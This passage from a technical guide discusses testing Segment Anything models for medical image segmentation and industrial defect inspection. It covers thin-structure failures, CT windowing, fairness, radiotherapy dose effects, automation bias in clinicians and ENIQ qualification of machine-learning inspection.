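SAM's image encoder divides the picture into patches of a fixed size. A large organ fills many patches, but a thin vessel crosses each patch as a narrow strip, so the encoder receives a lot of edge and very little interior. Zhang, Konz and colleagues measure this with the contour pixel rate:

contour pixel rate = number of the object's pixels close to its edge / total number of its pixels

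In the main setting, a pixel is "close" if it is within four pixels of the background. A square 100 pixels wide has a rate of 0.15, while a vessel six pixels wide has a rate of 1 because all its pixels are close.

One study tested the models on artificial images of objects cut from retinal vessels and satellite maps of roads. The rank correlation between a measure of how branched an object was and the IoU of its mask averaged −0.92, so the most branched objects almost always got the worst masks. On real images the correlation was weaker, at around −0.79 excluding two types of object with little variation. On photographs of retinal vessels, SAM's IoU was about 0.05.

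With dense branching, the models' main error was filling in the gaps and marking the whole network as one solid shape, rather than missing the fine branches. This error affected isolated thin structures less. Omissions also happen, and *Learning Generalizable 3D Medical Image Representations from Mask-Guided Self-Supervision* (2026) notes that SAM 2 missed tiny vessels and thin organ boundaries when it generated masks automatically.

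Further training raised SAM's average score, but SAM still scored lowest on the most branched objects, even among the images used for that training. Zhang, Konz and colleagues trained only the mask decoder, so retraining the encoder might work better. Models they trained from scratch for the same tasks did not show the sharp drop, which is a good reason to choose a specialist model for vessels. SAM 3 came out after this study, and its better results on some vessels suggest that the weakness may have become smaller.

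A tester should report results by target width in pixels and count missed targets separately. Enlarging the region around a small target before giving it to the model can also help. *Medical Segment Anything Model (MedSAM)* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of MedSAM research, found that higher input resolution improved the masks of small and thin structures.

### Contrast settings, artefacts and metal

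CT scanners record density on a scale of several thousand units, but models in the SAM family usually receive an image with 256 shades of grey. The software spreads a chosen range of densities, which radiologists call the window, across those shades. Chen and colleagues used a window from −1,024 to 2,000 units, in which a metastasis 40 units darker than the liver differs from it by about three shades. In a window only 400 units wide, it would differ by about 25.

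A poor window therefore creates the faint boundaries that cause leaks. The radiologist may not notice, because their screen can show a different window from the one the model receives. *Automatic Segmentation of 3D CT scans with SAM2 using a zero-shot approach* lists image preparation among the choices that strongly affected SAM 2's results.

The tester can run the same prompts on an image at several window settings and compare the measured volumes. If the volumes differ by more than the acceptance criterion allows, the software should apply one fixed window to the model's input, regardless of the window the user has chosen for display.

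Blur, noise and compression can also change a mask. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) describes MedSAM as fragile to variations in image quality and says that medical segmentation models often don't account for them.

*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) uses a test design that would also suit promptable models. It adds simulated artefacts to clean brain scans and runs TumorSynth, a segmentation model that needs no prompts, on both versions. It then calculates the Dice score between the two masks, which measures the model's stability rather than its accuracy. The masks should match because the artefacts change the brightness but leave the anatomy in place.

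For a promptable model, the tester would first use identical prompts on the original and blurred scans to isolate the effect of blur on the model. A second round with new human prompts would show whether people also click less accurately on a blurred scan.

Metal blocks so many X-rays that the CT image contains bright and dark streaks, which can hide a real edge or look like one. The mask may follow a streak or stop at it. Simulated streaks are useful for early tests, but the final test needs real patients with implants, with their results reported separately. If the model fails on these patients' scans, the intended use should exclude scans in which streaks cross the target.

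### New scanners and different patients

Scanners differ in sharpness, noise and contrast, so a new machine can cause domain shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. One study in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' review tested MedSAM on damaged areas of the brain's white matter in several public MRI collections. The average Dice score ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 across the collections. They also differ in patients and annotators, so the scanners may explain only part of the gap.

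A completely different type of image can have a much larger effect. In another study from the review, SAM 2 scored 0.35 and 0.20 on two sets of retinal scans made with light, while a medical version of SAM 2 scored 0.91 on both.

A hospital can isolate the effect of a new MRI scanner by scanning the same volunteers on the old and new machines and having the same people place the prompts on both sets of images. Extra CT scans would expose volunteers to radiation, but software can often turn the raw data from one CT scan into several images with different sharpness and slice thickness, which reproduces some of the differences between machines.

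A model may also be less accurate for some groups of patients. The review covers two studies of this. One tested MedSAM on heart MRI scans from 701 healthy volunteers and found that Dice scores differed by up to 10% between men and women, particularly for blood vessels. The other, *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Foundation Models* (2024), looked at five organs in 1,056 people and found that MedSAM's accuracy varied significantly with sex, age and body mass index (BMI). Zhang, Luo and colleagues call for larger studies at several hospitals before anyone draws firm conclusions.

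Which patients get worse results depends on the task. *FairMedFM* (2024) found that promptable models did worse for men on one set of skin lesion images but better for men when outlining lungs in another dataset. *A Survey on Trustworthiness in Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) cites a test of MedSAM on kidney CT scans in which accuracy fell as BMI rose but had no significant link with age. A hospital therefore can't assume that a gap found for one organ applies to another.

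Comparing patient groups may also miss the cause of a difference in accuracy. In the skin lesion study mentioned earlier, skin tone, unlike contrast, was only weakly linked to accuracy. The dataset covered a limited range of skin tones, so the gap could be larger in other patients. A tester should report both the patient groups and the image properties that might explain a difference.

Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. If the standard deviation is 0.15, as in the earlier scanner example, comparing 20 men with 20 women measures the gap only to within about 0.09. Measuring it to within 0.05 takes about 70 people in each group.

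### Errors that reviewers overlook

A smooth outline gives little information about how certain the model was. It marks where the probability crosses the cut-off, so it looks equally sharp whether the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.01 over two pixels or over twenty.

Older models often made easily visible errors, such as specks and ragged edges. *TAG* (2026), which studied SAM 3 on everyday images, found that its errors more often affect a whole object. In one example, the user asked for a pillow and SAM 3 outlined a cushion, with an IoU of 0.93 against the cushion's true outline. A reviewer who checks only whether the mask follows an edge would accept it. Keeping SAM 3's masks but correcting their labels raised its average IoU on one benchmark by 47 points, so the outlines were much better than the labels.

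A reviewer will usually catch a mask that floods the chest, or one that has jumped to a distant organ on the slice being viewed. These errors are large and contradict basic anatomy. Other errors are much harder to see:

- a mask that is one millimetre too large all the way round
- a small second tumour with no mask at all
- two extra slices at the end of a tumour
- a cyst outlined as neatly as the tumour beside it

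The reviewer can find the extra slices by viewing the scan from the side, where they appear as a step or a tail. A missed tumour is harder to find because no outline marks it. The reviewer has to search the scan with the masks hidden, ideally before seeing the model's result.

Software can show uncertain edges by drawing one line where the probability is 0.2 and another where it is 0.8. The reviewer can then check where the gap between the lines is wide. This would help with leaks, but the lines around the cyst could still be close together, because the predicted edge can be sharp even when the model has selected the wrong object.

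## Testing the model with clinicians on clinical tasks

A mask error matters to a patient only if it changes a measurement, a treatment plan or a decision. To find out whether it does, a hospital has to test the mask in the clinical task it is meant for and let clinicians correct it as they would in practice.

### From millimetres to dose

Suppose a mask stops 5 millimetres short of the true edge across a patch of 10 square centimetres, so it misses about 5 millilitres of tissue. If a surgeon wants the volume of a 1,500 millilitre liver, the measurement is 0.3% too low, which makes no difference.

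The same error at the edge of a 60 millilitre prostate target could leave cancer undertreated, although the Dice score would still be 0.96. Before planning the treatment, the radiotherapy team expands the outline by a safety margin to allow for movement and positioning errors. If the margin is 3 millimetres, the outermost missed tissue lies 2 millimetres past it. If the dose falls by 5% for each millimetre beyond the margin, that tissue receives about 63 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of the prescribed 70.

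A 7 millimetre margin would cover the missed patch. But for a round target, it would also raise the volume receiving the full dose from about 85 to 128 millilitres, and the extra tissue would include healthy bladder and rectum.

Even smaller errors may matter. Dong and colleagues, who ran the lung nodule study described earlier, cite research that linked errors of about 1 millimetre in prostate outlines to an 8–24% higher risk of recurrence.

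Clinicians find it hard to judge by eye which errors will affect the dose. Willmann, Kamath and colleagues surveyed experts about this in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*. *Theme Correction*, Kamath's summary of the research, reports that the ratings showed only weak to moderate agreement and that the experts wrongly classed 46% of equivalent outlines as worse.

It is better for the hospital to plan a treatment using the model's mask, then calculate the dose that the area inside the reference mask would receive. *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reverse can give misleading results. It measured how well plans made for the reference outline covered other outlines. In one patient, an AI outline that an oncologist had corrected had a lower Dice score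 than a manual outline (0.79 against 0.84) but appeared to get better coverage, because the AI outline was too small in the middle and a smaller target is easier to cover.

They also made a new plan for each outline, and all the plans met the clinic's criteria. This is only mildly reassuring, because a plan can fully cover an outline that is wrong.

### SAM 2 on prostate targets

Doucette, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Foundation Model for Prostate Radiotherapy Segmentation*, tested SAM 2 on CT scans of patients with prostate cancer. They gave it the correct outline on anywhere from every second slice to every tenth, and had it outline the rest.

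| Correct outline given on | Dice, prostate intact | HD95, prostate intact | Dice, after surgery | HD95, after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2nd slice | 0.956 | 1.8 mm | 0.952 | 2.0 mm |
| Every 10th slice | 0.856 | 4.4 mm | 0.751 | 11.0 mm |

After surgery, the target is the area where the prostate used to be, which has less clear edges. SAM 2 did almost as well there as on the intact prostate when it had every second slice, but much worse when it had every tenth. An HD95 of 11 millimetres is larger than even the 7 millimetre margin in the example above.

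SAM 2 was no better, and sometimes worse, than interpolation, a much simpler method that estimates the missing outlines from the shapes on neighbouring slices. Doucette and colleagues conclude that current general-purpose models are "likely inadequate" for this task.

The finding on how SAM 2 compares with interpolation may be less reliable than the finding on the effect of surgery. In their February 2025 preprint, Doucette and colleagues reported that SAM 2 outperformed interpolation and concluded that such models were "promising". In both versions of the study, SAM 2 did worse after surgery, particularly with few guiding slices.

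The study was retrospective, and the preprint describes patients from a single institution. The guiding outlines came from the reference masks. No clinician corrected SAM 2's masks, so the study can't show whether using them as drafts would save time.

It also tested a general model without medical training. *Segment anything model (SAM)-driven prompt-guided interactive delineation of gross tumor volume* describes a version of SAM trained further on 60 rectal cancer cases and tested on 40. Doctors draw boxes on a few slices, and software interpolates the boxes in between. Boxes on three slices gave about the same accuracy as boxes on every slice. Both the extra training and the target, a tumour rather than the space left by an operation, may have helped.

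### Tumours on daily MRI scans

Some radiotherapy machines include an MRI scanner so that doctors can adapt the treatment to the patient's anatomy each day. Someone has to outline the tumour while the patient lies on the table, which makes a fast promptable model attractive.

Blöcker, Delopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *GTV segmentation in MRI guided radiotherapy with promptable foundation models*, collected 631 tumour outlines from 552 patients at six institutions. They set aside 15 outlines for development and tested 19 combinations of model and prompt on the rest. The table gives median Dice scores for some of these combinations.

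| Prompt | SAM 2 | MedSAM2 | nnInteractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Box on one slice | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Mask on one slice | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Masks on three slices, one in each direction | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Even with the best combination, a quarter of the masks scored below about 0.80. In a common failure, the model followed another structure that stood out more clearly than the tumour. Blöcker and colleagues conclude that none of the models should run without an expert to check and correct the masks.

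They also compared the scores with published figures for agreement between experts. For pelvic tumours, nnInteractive scored 0.88, while one study found agreement of 0.71 between experts. This comparison favours the model, because every prompt came from the reference masks and the best prompts already showed part of the correct edge.

Blöcker and colleagues did not measure correction time or dose. The best prompt requires a doctor to draw three outlines by hand. If the slices are 3 millimetres apart, this might save a lot of drawing on a 30 millimetre tumour, which covers about ten slices, but less on a 12 millimetre tumour, which covers only four.

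### Abdominal organs on CT

In *Using Segment Anything Model 2 for Zero-Shot 3D Segmentation of Abdominal Organs*, Yamagishi, Hanaoka and colleagues (2025) tested SAM 2 on 123 CT scans from eight institutions. A program placed five points inside each organ and five just outside it on one slice, and SAM 2 extended the resulting mask to the slices on either side. With the best of three starting slices for each organ, the average Dice score was 0.82 for the liver, 0.89 for the spleen and 0.86–0.87 for the kidneys, but only 0.53 for the gallbladder, 0.36 for the pancreas and 0.20–0.31 for the adrenal glands.

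The liver's average score fell to 0.70 when SAM 2 started near the top of the organ instead of near the bottom. In one patient, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.36. Leaving out the points outside the organ also lowered scores, especially for small organs. The scores for both adrenal glands fell by about 0.12.

Yamagishi and colleagues point out that kidney volume can help predict kidney function, but they scored overlap rather than errors in volume. The program also used the reference mask to place the outside points only two or three voxels from the organ's edge. The study therefore suggests which organs are worth testing further, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist could rely on the measured volumes.

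### How much time correction takes

The time a clinician needs to turn a draft into an acceptable mask is often more informative for a busy department than the draft's Dice score. Ma and colleagues measured this time over three rounds in their user study of MedSAM2. After each of the first two rounds, they trained the model further on the corrected masks.

| Average seconds for each | Manual | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
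|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion on CT | 526 | 289 | 185 | 74 |
| Liver lesion on MRI | 520 | 241 | 151 | 65 |
| Frame of heart ultrasound | 102 | 66 | 23 | 8 |

The reported saving of more than 85% comes from the third round. The first-round savings of 36–54% are more relevant to a hospital that installs a frozen version.

Even these figures are uncertain, because the manual times for lesions come from one senior radiologist who outlined five cases of each type, while two radiology students made the corrections. The students also opened several lesions at once to save time, so not all of the saving came from the model.

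The MRI figures have another problem. Each lesion appeared in eight scans, and Ma and colleagues put the scan that seemed hardest for the model in the first round. Later rounds therefore had easier scans of lesions the model had already trained on.

Other studies suggest that the time saved depends on the user. In Dong and colleagues' study, SAM made the medical student and the people without medical training about 30% faster, while the senior radiologist became slightly slower. The radiologist was already quick at drawing outlines and had to learn a different way of working. Everyone became more accurate, and the people without medical training improved the most. However, they often failed on ground-glass nodules, which look like a faint haze on the scan, so these nodules still needed an expert.

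Isensee and colleagues found that nnInteractive reduced annotation time by 72%, but they tested it on only 12 lesions. *Promptable segmentation with region exploration enables minimal-effort expert-level prostate cancer delineation* (2026) reports a tenfold reduction in annotation time. For automatic outlining in general, *Auto-Contouring in Residency* cites a smaller time saving of 20–40%. It also cites a survey in which about half of radiation oncologists used automatic outlines for healthy organs at least half the time, but only about 3% used them for targets.

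A fair timing study would have the same clinicians outline similar cases with and without the model, in random order. It would measure the time from opening the scan to approving the mask, including any check by a second person. It would also need to score the approved masks against independent references, because clinicians can finish fastest by accepting the model's mask without correcting it.

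### When clinicians follow the draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement. In the main experiments on outlining, doctors corrected drafts as they would with a promptable model, although none of the experiments used one.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, had 13 doctors correct draft outlines of bladder cancer targets. The drafts came from algorithms that transfer an outline from one scan to another. Each doctor saw the same ten cases in three sessions, with a different algorithm's draft each time, and did not know which algorithm had produced it. They focused their analysis on 13 patches of target surface where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 millimetres. Landmarks such as bone showed where the outline belonged.

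The worse draft led to the worse final outline in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). If the drafts had no influence, this would have happened about half the time.

After doctors corrected a draft, about 70% of its error remained on average, so a draft that was 7 millimetres out would end up about 5 millimetres out. The share ranged from 43% for the best doctor to roughly 100% for the worst, and was somewhat lower for doctors with at least two years' experience. Combining the outlines of all 13 doctors still left about 62% of the error, because the draft had biased them in the same direction.

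These errors could affect treatment. With a 3 millimetre margin, 38% of the patches would have received less than 95% of the prescribed dose before correction and 23% afterwards. A 7 millimetre margin reduced this to 8%. The patches were small, typically 1.4% of the target's volume, and Guberina and colleagues chose places where the drafts differed greatly. But on the rest of the surface, where the drafts were much closer together, about 75% of the difference between them also remained after correction.

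In a study by Arjmandi and colleagues, two experienced oncologists outlined prostates by hand and, two months later, corrected drafts from commercial AI software. With the drafts, the Dice score between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But their accuracy against an expert panel's outlines fell, from 0.85 to 0.81 for one oncologist and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the other. Accuracy did not fall for the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges.

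Two oncologists are too few to estimate the effect reliably, and both worked by hand first, so the order may have influenced the results. Still, the study shows why better agreement is not enough. In *IMVS*, the nine residents' accepted masks had an average Dice score of 0.89 against each other. The residents may have agreed because the masks were right, or because the software had given them similar drafts.

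Experiments outside segmentation have found even stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

### Can an imperfect draft still help?

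Human outlines vary too, and a draft can reduce that variation. *From Vision to Context* (Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues, 2026) notes that differences between doctors' outlines cause more uncertainty in radiotherapy than patient positioning or organ motion. Arjmandi and colleagues add that some apparent bias may be deliberate. An oncologist may notice a small error and leave it because correcting it would not change the treatment.

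Whether a draft helps overall depends on how large its errors are. Suppose that doctors working from scratch are typically 3 millimetres out at a given point on the edge, with no consistent direction. Suppose also that a draft halves this individual variation to 1.5 millimetres, but that 70% of the draft's own error remains. Then:

typical final error = √((0.7 × draft error)² + 1.5²)

Starting from a draft is more accurate than working from scratch only when the draft's error is below about 3.7 millimetres. A draft error of 2 millimetres typically leads to a final error of 2.1 millimetres, and a draft error of 5 millimetres leads to a final error of 3.8 millimetres.

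A draft error that recurs in the same place is especially harmful because it underdoses the same part of the target at every treatment session.

A hospital can measure automation bias by giving clinicians past scans with draft segmentations, some good and some with known errors, and calculating how much of each error remains after they correct the drafts. If radiologists leave 70% of an error that makes a tumour's volume 20% too large, the reported volume will still be 14% too large.

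This test would be particularly useful for promptable models. A radiologist who placed the prompt may check the result more carefully, or may trust it more because it seems like their own work. None of the experiments above can show which is more common.

Telling users to correct the draft, as IRISeg's instructions do, is not enough, since the doctors in both outlining experiments knew they were supposed to correct the drafts they were given. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests showing users where the output is uncertain and training them on situations where the software is unreliable. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists also covers automation bias in *Auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), its guidance on the daily use of automatic outlines. The planted-error test can show whether such measures work.

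### Which studies exist

| Study design | Question it can answer | Published for promptable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective comparison | How close are the masks to past outlines? | Many |
| Blinded rating | Would experts accept the outline without knowing who or what drew it? | Some ratings, not all clearly blinded |
| Timed correction | How long does an acceptable mask take? | Several, mostly small |
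| Silent running | Does the model cope with every eligible patient? | Apparently none |
| Prospective trial | Does using the model improve care? | Apparently none |

Kombat and colleagues searched for studies of prompt-driven models that outline radiotherapy targets, and found 13 published by April 2026. They count six that included an evaluation by radiation oncologists. That count seems too high, because one of the six, Blöcker and colleagues' study, used only simulated prompts and calculated scores.

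RT-SAM, a model based on MedSAM2 that outlines targets for cancer of the upper throat, received the most favourable ratings in the review. Eight oncologists found its outlines acceptable in more than 97% of cases and generally preferred them to manual ones. However, another network generated the prompts, so the result does not show how RT-SAM performs when doctors place them. Ratings also depend on judging outlines by eye, which Willmann and colleagues' survey suggests is unreliable for assessing dose.

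*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas-based segmentation tool* describes a good design for a blinded rating. Each oncologist judged their own manual outlines and corrected drafts, mixed with those of colleagues, without knowing who had drawn them or how. A hospital could use the same design for a promptable model and add some deliberately poor outlines to check that raters notice them.

### Silent running and prospective trials

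In silent running, the model processes new patients' scans alongside normal care, but nobody uses its masks for treatment. This exposes problems that may not appear in a selected test set, such as incomplete scans, unusual anatomy and software that fails to load a file.

A promptable model cannot run silently on its own because someone has to prompt it. If the treating radiologist prompts it, seeing the mask may influence their own measurement. A second radiologist could place the prompts instead, or the treating radiologist could do so after signing the report. The hospital might test the imaginary liver product this way on every eligible patient for three months. It would then count the scans the product could not process, the masks that needed major correction, and the patients for whom its volume measurement would have led to a different treatment decision.

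In a prospective trial, the masks can affect patients' care. The hospital can randomly assign patients to outlining with or without the model, and set the outcomes and safety limits in advance. Specialist models already have some evidence of this kind. Ma and colleagues cite a blinded, randomised trial in which a heart ultrasound model saved sonographers and cardiologists time. RSNA's *Custom DL-based prostate and OAR MRI segmentation software for LDRPBT* (2022) lists a prospective evaluation of a specialist model for prostate radiotherapy.

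*Domain-Specialized Interactive Segmentation Framework for Meningioma Radiotherapy Planning* (2025) presents a model for outlining a type of brain tumour. It tested the model with simulated users and calls for prospective studies. Scientist Live's *New scientific review gives medical imaging foundation models a clinical reality test* reports on a July 2026 review, which found that the evidence for medical imaging foundation models in general still came largely from public benchmarks, past cases and controlled settings. The review recommends interactive segmentation as one of the more feasible uses because a clinician can check the result.

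Few trials will be large enough to measure survival or recurrence. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in recurrence from 10% to 8%, and it might take years. A small study that finds no difference in outcomes is therefore weak evidence of safety. Cleveland Clinic's *Clinical outcomes for AI vs physician drawn contours after prostate brachytherapy comparable* describes one such study, of patients with radioactive implants in the prostate. The AI's outlines differed considerably from the doctors', but patient outcomes were similar. The outlines were used to check implants already in place, so a poor outline could not have changed the radiation the implants delivered.

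A more practical trial would measure the dose to independently outlined targets and organs, how many treatment decisions change, and the clinicians' total working time. These results would be available within months, and a hospital could stop using the model if the dose to the targets fell.

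## Qualifying the model for industrial inspection

A radiologist who prompts a model has usually seen the tumour already, whereas industrial inspection has to determine whether a part has a defect at all, and most parts have none. Many defects are not objects. A dent is a change in the shape of a surface, and a delamination is a gap between two bonded layers, often visible only with ultrasound or X-rays. The production line may also run without anyone checking the masks.

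Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), who work at the battery maker LG Energy Solution, add in *UniSpector* that new types of defect keep appearing and that even experts struggle to describe some of them in words. They prompt their model with example images instead of phrases. They also use an IoU threshold of 0.5 to count a defect as found, because the edges of dents and scratches are too fuzzy for a stricter threshold to be very meaningful.

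### Text prompts on real factory images

*Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?* (Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a short prompt such as "defect" could replace a trained inspection model. The team, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Bosch, used acoustic images of packaged electronics. A machine makes each image by moving an ultrasonic head over a part in a water bath and turning the echo at each position into a shade of grey. The defects were cracks, voids and delaminations.

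Each of the four systems tested combines the original SAM from 2023 with other networks that link words to images. The table gives the average IoU on images that contained a target.

| Images | Grounding DINO + SAM | SAM + CLIP | CLIP Surgery + SAM | SAA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 acoustic images with defects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 76 public photographs of damaged carpet, wood and similar materials | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
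| 60 photographs of cats | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

A test on cat images confirmed that the software worked. On the acoustic images, Grounding DINO + SAM marked large areas of undamaged material as defective, and the other systems missed the defects.

A small classifier trained on labelled acoustic images did much better, with an F2 score of 0.82. The F2 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of defective parts that raise an alarm), and gives recall more weight:

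F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and only had to sort images into good and bad. But the comparison does show that the images contain enough information to find the defects.

Baeuerle and colleagues also gave the images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts text and pictures. It scored 0.99 on the public photographs, and a factory that relied on that result would have expected almost perfect inspection. On the acoustic images it scored at most 0.37, even with a prompt that process engineers helped write, which is lower than the 0.41 that a program would have scored by rejecting every part.

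The study covers one kind of image and only 32 defective examples, and its models are now old. It can't show how SAM 3, which accepts phrases directly as prompts, would perform on the same parts.

### SAM 3 on cracks, scratches and pores

Carion and colleagues say SAM 3 was developed mainly for research, and they expect further training to improve it in specialised fields. Tests from 2026 support that expectation, although the results vary a lot.

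SAM 3 does best on clear photographs of cracks. *Rapid-Deployment Crack Measurement Based on SAM3 Semantic-Edge Response Decoding* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the unmodified model on five public datasets, using the word "crack" as the prompt. Its average IoU was 0.54, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for networks trained on each dataset. Its IoU on individual datasets ranged from 0.24 to 0.80.

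Even so, the crack lengths measured from SAM 3's masks were wrong by 22% on average. If the software underestimated the 60 millimetre crack from the earlier example by that much, it would report 47 millimetres and accept the part. Song and colleagues reduced the average error to 17% by measuring the crack from the network's internal response instead of its final mask.

*SAM3-LoRA* (Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results on images of tunnel linings and on a public set of images of concrete surfaces. The table shows IoU for each defect before and after further training, using whichever of two training methods worked better for that defect. Spalling is concrete breaking away from the surface.

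| Defect | SAM 3 as released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Crack, tunnel | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Spalling, tunnel | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Water ingress, tunnel | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Crack, concrete surfaces | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Spalling, concrete surfaces | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The training changed less than 2% of the model's weights and used only a few hundred original images from each dataset. The water ingress result is uncertain because just five test images showed that defect.

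Malaisree and colleagues highlight an IoU of 0.86 for the concrete surfaces after training. That figure pools the pixels of all images, so large patches of spalling count for more than thin cracks. The average over individual images and prompts, which is close to the sample-level IoU described earlier, was only 0.58.

Further training can also cause a model to outline a defect when the prompt names something else. Ordinary defect datasets list only the defects that are present, so a model trained on them never sees a prompt for which the right answer is an empty mask. After such training, SAM 3 outlined a crack when the prompt was "car". None of the study's ten measures could detect this failure, because every test prompt named something in the image. The remedy was to include prompts for absent defects and everyday objects during training. A factory should include such prompts in its test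 too.

Other studies describe similar errors on thin defects. *CoRe-SAM3* (2026) reports that SAM 3 misses faint cracks, mistakes joints, scratches and shadow edges for cracks, and misplaces the edges of the cracks it finds. In *SynSur* (2026), SAM 3's masks of faint artificial scratches were often displaced or much too large.

Adding SAM to a trained detector does not necessarily help. *A Dataset and Benchmark for End-of-Life Desktop Disassembly* (2026) tested models on computer components such as screws and connectors. Redrawing a trained model's masks with SAM 2.1 or SAM 3 made them less precise. Without further training, SAM 3 was less precise than every trained system, but after training on the task it was the most precise over most of the range tested.

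There is less evidence for images of the inside of a part. *DCM-SAM* (2026) covers X-ray CT scans of 3D-printed parts. The original SAM had an IoU of 0.14 for pores in simulated scans and 0.49 in real ones, and a version adapted to the task reached 0.36 and 0.64. Among medical versions of SAM, MedSAM did worse than the original on the real scans, at 0.34, and SAM-Med2D did better, at 0.58.

### When SAM labels and a smaller model inspects

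A factory can also use SAM to prepare training data and leave the inspection to a smaller, faster model. *Boxes2Pixels* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) did this with about 13,000 drone photographs of wind turbines. People had already drawn boxes around damage and dirt. The original SAM turned each box into a mask, and a small student network learned from the masks.

SAM's masks included shadows and left out thin cracks. To keep the student model from copying all of these mistakes, Lendering and colleagues treated a pixel as a defect during training if SAM had labelled it as background but the student predicted a defect with more than 90% confidence. They did not use the student's predictions to change defect labels to background.

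Measured against hand-drawn masks, the student found 81% of the defect pixels with this correction, up from 62% without it. Its precision, calculated from the published recall and IoU, fell from about 0.78 to 0.73. The higher recall is probably worth the lower precision in inspections where someone checks the alarms, but less so where each alarm stops a turbine.

The correction raised IoU by 0.10 when measured against the hand-drawn masks, but by less than 0.02 when measured against SAM's own masks. The gain was smaller against SAM's masks because they lacked the defects that the student had recovered.

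The paper's abstract presents the gains from this correction as gains over the strongest competing network, but the gains over that network were slightly smaller. Most of them were also in finding dirt. For damage, the more serious category, the student's IoU was 0.717 and the best competitor's was 0.715.

In this arrangement, the manufacturer has to qualify the student model. SAM doesn't process images from the production line, so replacing it with a newer version doesn't affect inspection results until someone retrains the student.

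### ENIQ's four cases of use

Nuclear power stations have a well-developed procedure for showing that an inspection method works. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), known as Recommended Practice 13, extends this procedure to trained models used in non-destructive testing, which looks for flaws without damaging the part. ENIQ wrote the document for nuclear components but notes that its principles also apply to manufacturing and other industries.

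How much the operator has to prove depends on the model's role:

| Case | Role of the model | What to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person analyses all the data, and the model checks it separately | Arguably nothing, unless the model's results influence the person |
| 2 | A person analyses all the data and sees the model's alerts | The model, because its alerts influence the person |
| 3 | A person looks only where the model raises an alert | Mainly whether the model finds and locates flaws |
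| 4 | The model works alone | Finding, locating, describing and sizing flaws |

ENIQ concludes that all four cases need qualification, because it is hard to keep the person in the first case independent. The experiments on doctors who corrected draft outlines support this caution.

The use of a promptable model can shift from one of these cases to another without any change to the software. If inspectors start skipping images in which SAM 3 found nothing, the factory has moved from case 2 to case 3, and any crack the model misses passes inspection.

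### Technical justification, frozen software and blind trials

The operator first writes a technical justification, which collects all the evidence that the inspection will work. For a conventional ultrasonic test, much of this evidence is physical reasoning about how sound reflects from a crack. Little such reasoning is available for a neural network, so ENIQ expects the evidence to come mainly from experiments. The justification must explain the choice of model and how it might fail, and describe the training data in enough detail for others to judge whether it covers the relevant flaws.

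This last requirement is difficult for a factory that downloads SAM 3. Meta trained the model on a huge collection of general images, and the factory can't show that they included anything like the flaws it inspects for. It therefore has to rely more on its own trials.

ENIQ also asks for qualification data that is independent of the data used to train and tune the model. The model must be frozen before qualification. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but nobody may use its results until that copy is also qualified.

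Recommended Practice 13 predates SAM by two years and does not cover prompts. Its expectation that trained models are highly repeatable is reasonable if software always sends the same phrase or box, but less so if inspectors place clicks by hand, as the study of twenty medical students showed. For a promptable model, the frozen package should include the exact phrase, the score cut-off and any detector that draws the boxes.

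Conventional qualification often uses open trials to test the procedure and blind trials to test the inspectors. In an open trial, the team knows where the flaws are. ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for machine learning, in which the developers know nothing about the test data in advance. The trial should include flaws that are physically hard to detect and flaw types that were rare in the training data. It can also include flaws below the required size, to show how much margin the model has.

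### What the 2026 guidance adds

ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* sets out the general procedure that Recommended Practice 13, on machine learning, builds on. The April 2026 edition adds Recommended Practice 13 to its list of recommended practices but contains no detailed rules of its own for trained models. It still gives preference to open trials for procedures and equipment, so an operator should agree on the type of trial with the qualification body, the independent panel that assesses the evidence.

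ENIQ considers qualification impossible if nobody can specify the types and positions of the defects. A factory can therefore qualify SAM 3 to find surface cracks at least 4 millimetres long near the bolt holes of a steel bracket, but it can't qualify the prompt "find any defect". That prompt may still be useful as an extra search, as long as nobody treats an empty result as evidence that the part is sound.

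A certificate for a procedure or equipment can remain valid indefinitely if nothing relevant changes. The qualification body must review any technical change and decide whether the certificate still applies. Such changes would include replacing SAM 3 with SAM 3.1 or rewording the prompt. The certificate can also state limits, such as qualifying the system to find cracks but not to measure them. Such a limit would suit a model whose length measurements are often 22% out.

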